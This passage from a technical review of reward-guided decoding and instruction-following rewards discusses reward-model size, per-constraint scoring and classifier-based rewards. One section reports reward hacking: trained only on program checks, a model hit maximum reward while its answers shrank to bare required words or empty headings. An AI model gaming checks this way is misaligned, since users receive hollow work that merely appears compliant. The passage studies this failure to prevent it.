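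The advantage appears when there are more than two possible responses. Wang and colleagues prove that the best bounded reward function is a step: it gives B to every response that scores above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold is the average original reward that the guided model itself achieves, and the decoder can find it by bisection from a few scored samples. In practice they use a smoothed step,

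B · σ( a · ( r − threshold ) )

where a sets how sharp the step is.

In the example with flawed responses, the threshold falls just below 1 when λ · B = 5. Good and flawed responses then earn the same bonus, and the decoder produces 97% good responses and 0.5% flawed ones. But the method treats the reward model's scores as the user's true preferences, so once λ · B exceeds about 6.7, the threshold rises above 1 and only the flawed responses earn the bonus. The bound therefore provides the protection, while the threshold helps the decoder get more reward within it. A fixed cap at 1 would be safe at any λ in this example, but a developer would have to know where to put it.

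Shaping raised the average reward of ARGS in all four settings in the paper, for example from 3.23 to 3.33 with Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses at least as good as those of plain ARGS on 59% to 75% of prompts. Ties count in favour of shaping, so it would score above 50% even if the two methods were equally good. Shaping adds only about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response, so it is worth trying for anyone who already uses ARGS. The tests covered general helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show whether shaping improves compliance with specific constraints.

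### What a larger reward model can and cannot fix

Reward-model size made little difference to Energy-Based Decoding on Math500, and Wang and colleagues conclude from a wider test that the method doesn't depend on a large reward model. Their results with the smallest and largest reward models were:

| Base model | Reward model | Math500 | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (code) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
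| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6B | 72.0% | 32.8% | 62.2% | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8B | 72.2% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.6B | 79.2% | 41.4% | 68.9% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 8B | 81.8% | 39.8% | 61.0% | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.6B | 72.4% | 36.8% | 56.1% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8B | 72.4% | 35.3% | 54.9% | 4.2 |

The 0.6B model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. Its judgements of code are unlikely to be that much better, so the settings may simply suit it. Its scores for the first two base models match those in the paper's main results, and the decoder was probably tuned with it.

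The test provides little evidence about instruction following because it leaves out AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, where the paper reports its largest gains. Its base models are also only pretrained, and even a small reward model can probably distinguish an answer from rambling. Further gains may require finer distinctions. Sampling 16 responses per prompt also gives the decoder few chances to find one that the reward model overrates.

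Huang and colleagues' GSM8K results show that the choice of reward model can matter a great deal, at least with thousands of samples. Their four reward models differed in training data and base model as well as size, so size alone may not explain the differences. Shinoda and colleagues found that a 70B reward model led two reward-model benchmarks, with 96.6% accuracy on one. But when they used reward models to label training data, the 70B model had no clear advantage over small ones. Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the 70B model's labels, and 44.5% when trained on labels from a 2B model with a length penalty. The penalty also lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, so part of the gain came from shorter answers.

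On IF-RewardBench, a 70B reward model scored 0.124, slightly below the 8B Skywork model. More parameters don't seem to fix these reward models' errors. A larger model is still trained on the same kind of preference pairs, in which breaking a constraint has little effect on which response is preferred.

### Scoring each constraint separately

A more direct fix is to give the scorer the list of constraints. This raised the correlation of every general model that Wen and colleagues tested both ways, such as from 0.270 to 0.422 for GLM-4.6. But it didn't help much in picking the best of eight responses, where overall comparison did better than the list for eight of the twelve general models. Ties are a likely reason, because with only a handful of yes/no answers per response, several responses often share the top score. An overall score could break these ties.

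Small models are also poor at checking constraints. The F1 score for detecting violations combines the share of real violations that a judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. Humans scored 0.744, Gemini 3 Pro 0.681 and Qwen3 8B 0.282. Checking many drafts during decoding takes much less compute with the small model than with the large one.

Training a small model for this one job may help. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, divide constraints into hard ones, which a program can check, and soft ones, such as a particular style. Their method builds a classifier for the soft constraints without human labels:

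1. Start with an instruction and add constraints one at a time.
2. After each addition, let the model write a response.
3. Label the response written with the new constraint as meeting it, and the response written just before as failing it.
4. Train a classifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a response meets a given constraint.

Some of these labels must be wrong, because a response can be formal even if nobody asked for formality, but they agreed closely with human judgements. The reward for a response to an instruction with k constraints is the average

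r(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 or 0 for a hard constraint and the classifier's probability for a soft one.

Ren and colleagues used this reward in reinforcement learning, which raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's loose prompt-level score on IFEval from 73.8 to 83.0. For a 7B reasoning model, they also tried removing the program checks and letting the classifier score everything. This lowered the model's score by 4.2 points on IFEval and by 6.9 points on Collie, a benchmark with different constraints. The program checks therefore add information that the classifier doesn't supply, even for constraints it could learn.

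The same reward would work for best-of-N without changes, but token-by-token guidance would also need a value model. Averaging lets a decoder trade one constraint for another, because a response that meets four out of five scores 0.8 whichever one it breaks. If the user needs all five, multiplying the probabilities is better.

### Passing the check and neglecting the task

A program check tests only its own constraint, so training on program checks alone can badly degrade responses. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, a dataset whose rewards come only from program checks. The reward reached its maximum, while the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. Some responses contained only the required words, and later ones had empty section headings or repeated a single phrase.

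In their own training set, LIFT-Train, the reward depends partly on the content of the response. Each task asks for a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to individual sections. In one task about the ice hockey world championships, a section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the championships began. A program checks how often the word appears, and a language model judges the explanation.

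| Qwen2.5 7B, score in % | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

IFTrain produced large gains on IFEval and IFBench, which use similar program checks, and small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which also test content. LIFT-Train avoided the collapse, and so did a version without outlines whose prompts look more like IFTrain's. This supports Goldstein and colleagues' view that content constraints prevented the collapse. But LIFT-Train improved scores on other benchmarks by only about one point or less. Its judge also has an F1 score of only 0.73 against human annotations, so a strong enough optimiser could exploit the judge's errors too.

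Guided decoding is less exposed to this failure than training. Best-of-16 can return only what the base model writes on its own, and an instruction-tuned model rarely replies with nothing but the required words. But selecting drafts with a program check can still favour lazy answers. Suppose a user forbids commas, and 90% of the base model's drafts are full answers while 10% are one-line answers. If 2% of the full answers and 60% of the one-line answers contain no comma, then 77% of the drafts that pass are one-line answers, and a decoder that returns any passing draft would usually return one of these.

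An ordinary reward model could help here. The program would discard every draft with a comma, and the reward model would choose the best of the rest, which is the kind of comparison it was built for. This combination needs more samples than the check alone. Sixteen drafts include at least one full answer without commas only 25% of the time, and raising that to 90% takes about 127 drafts. Token-level guidance could produce such an answer with less sampling, but its value model would have to learn from a reward that reflects both comma avoidance and answer quality.
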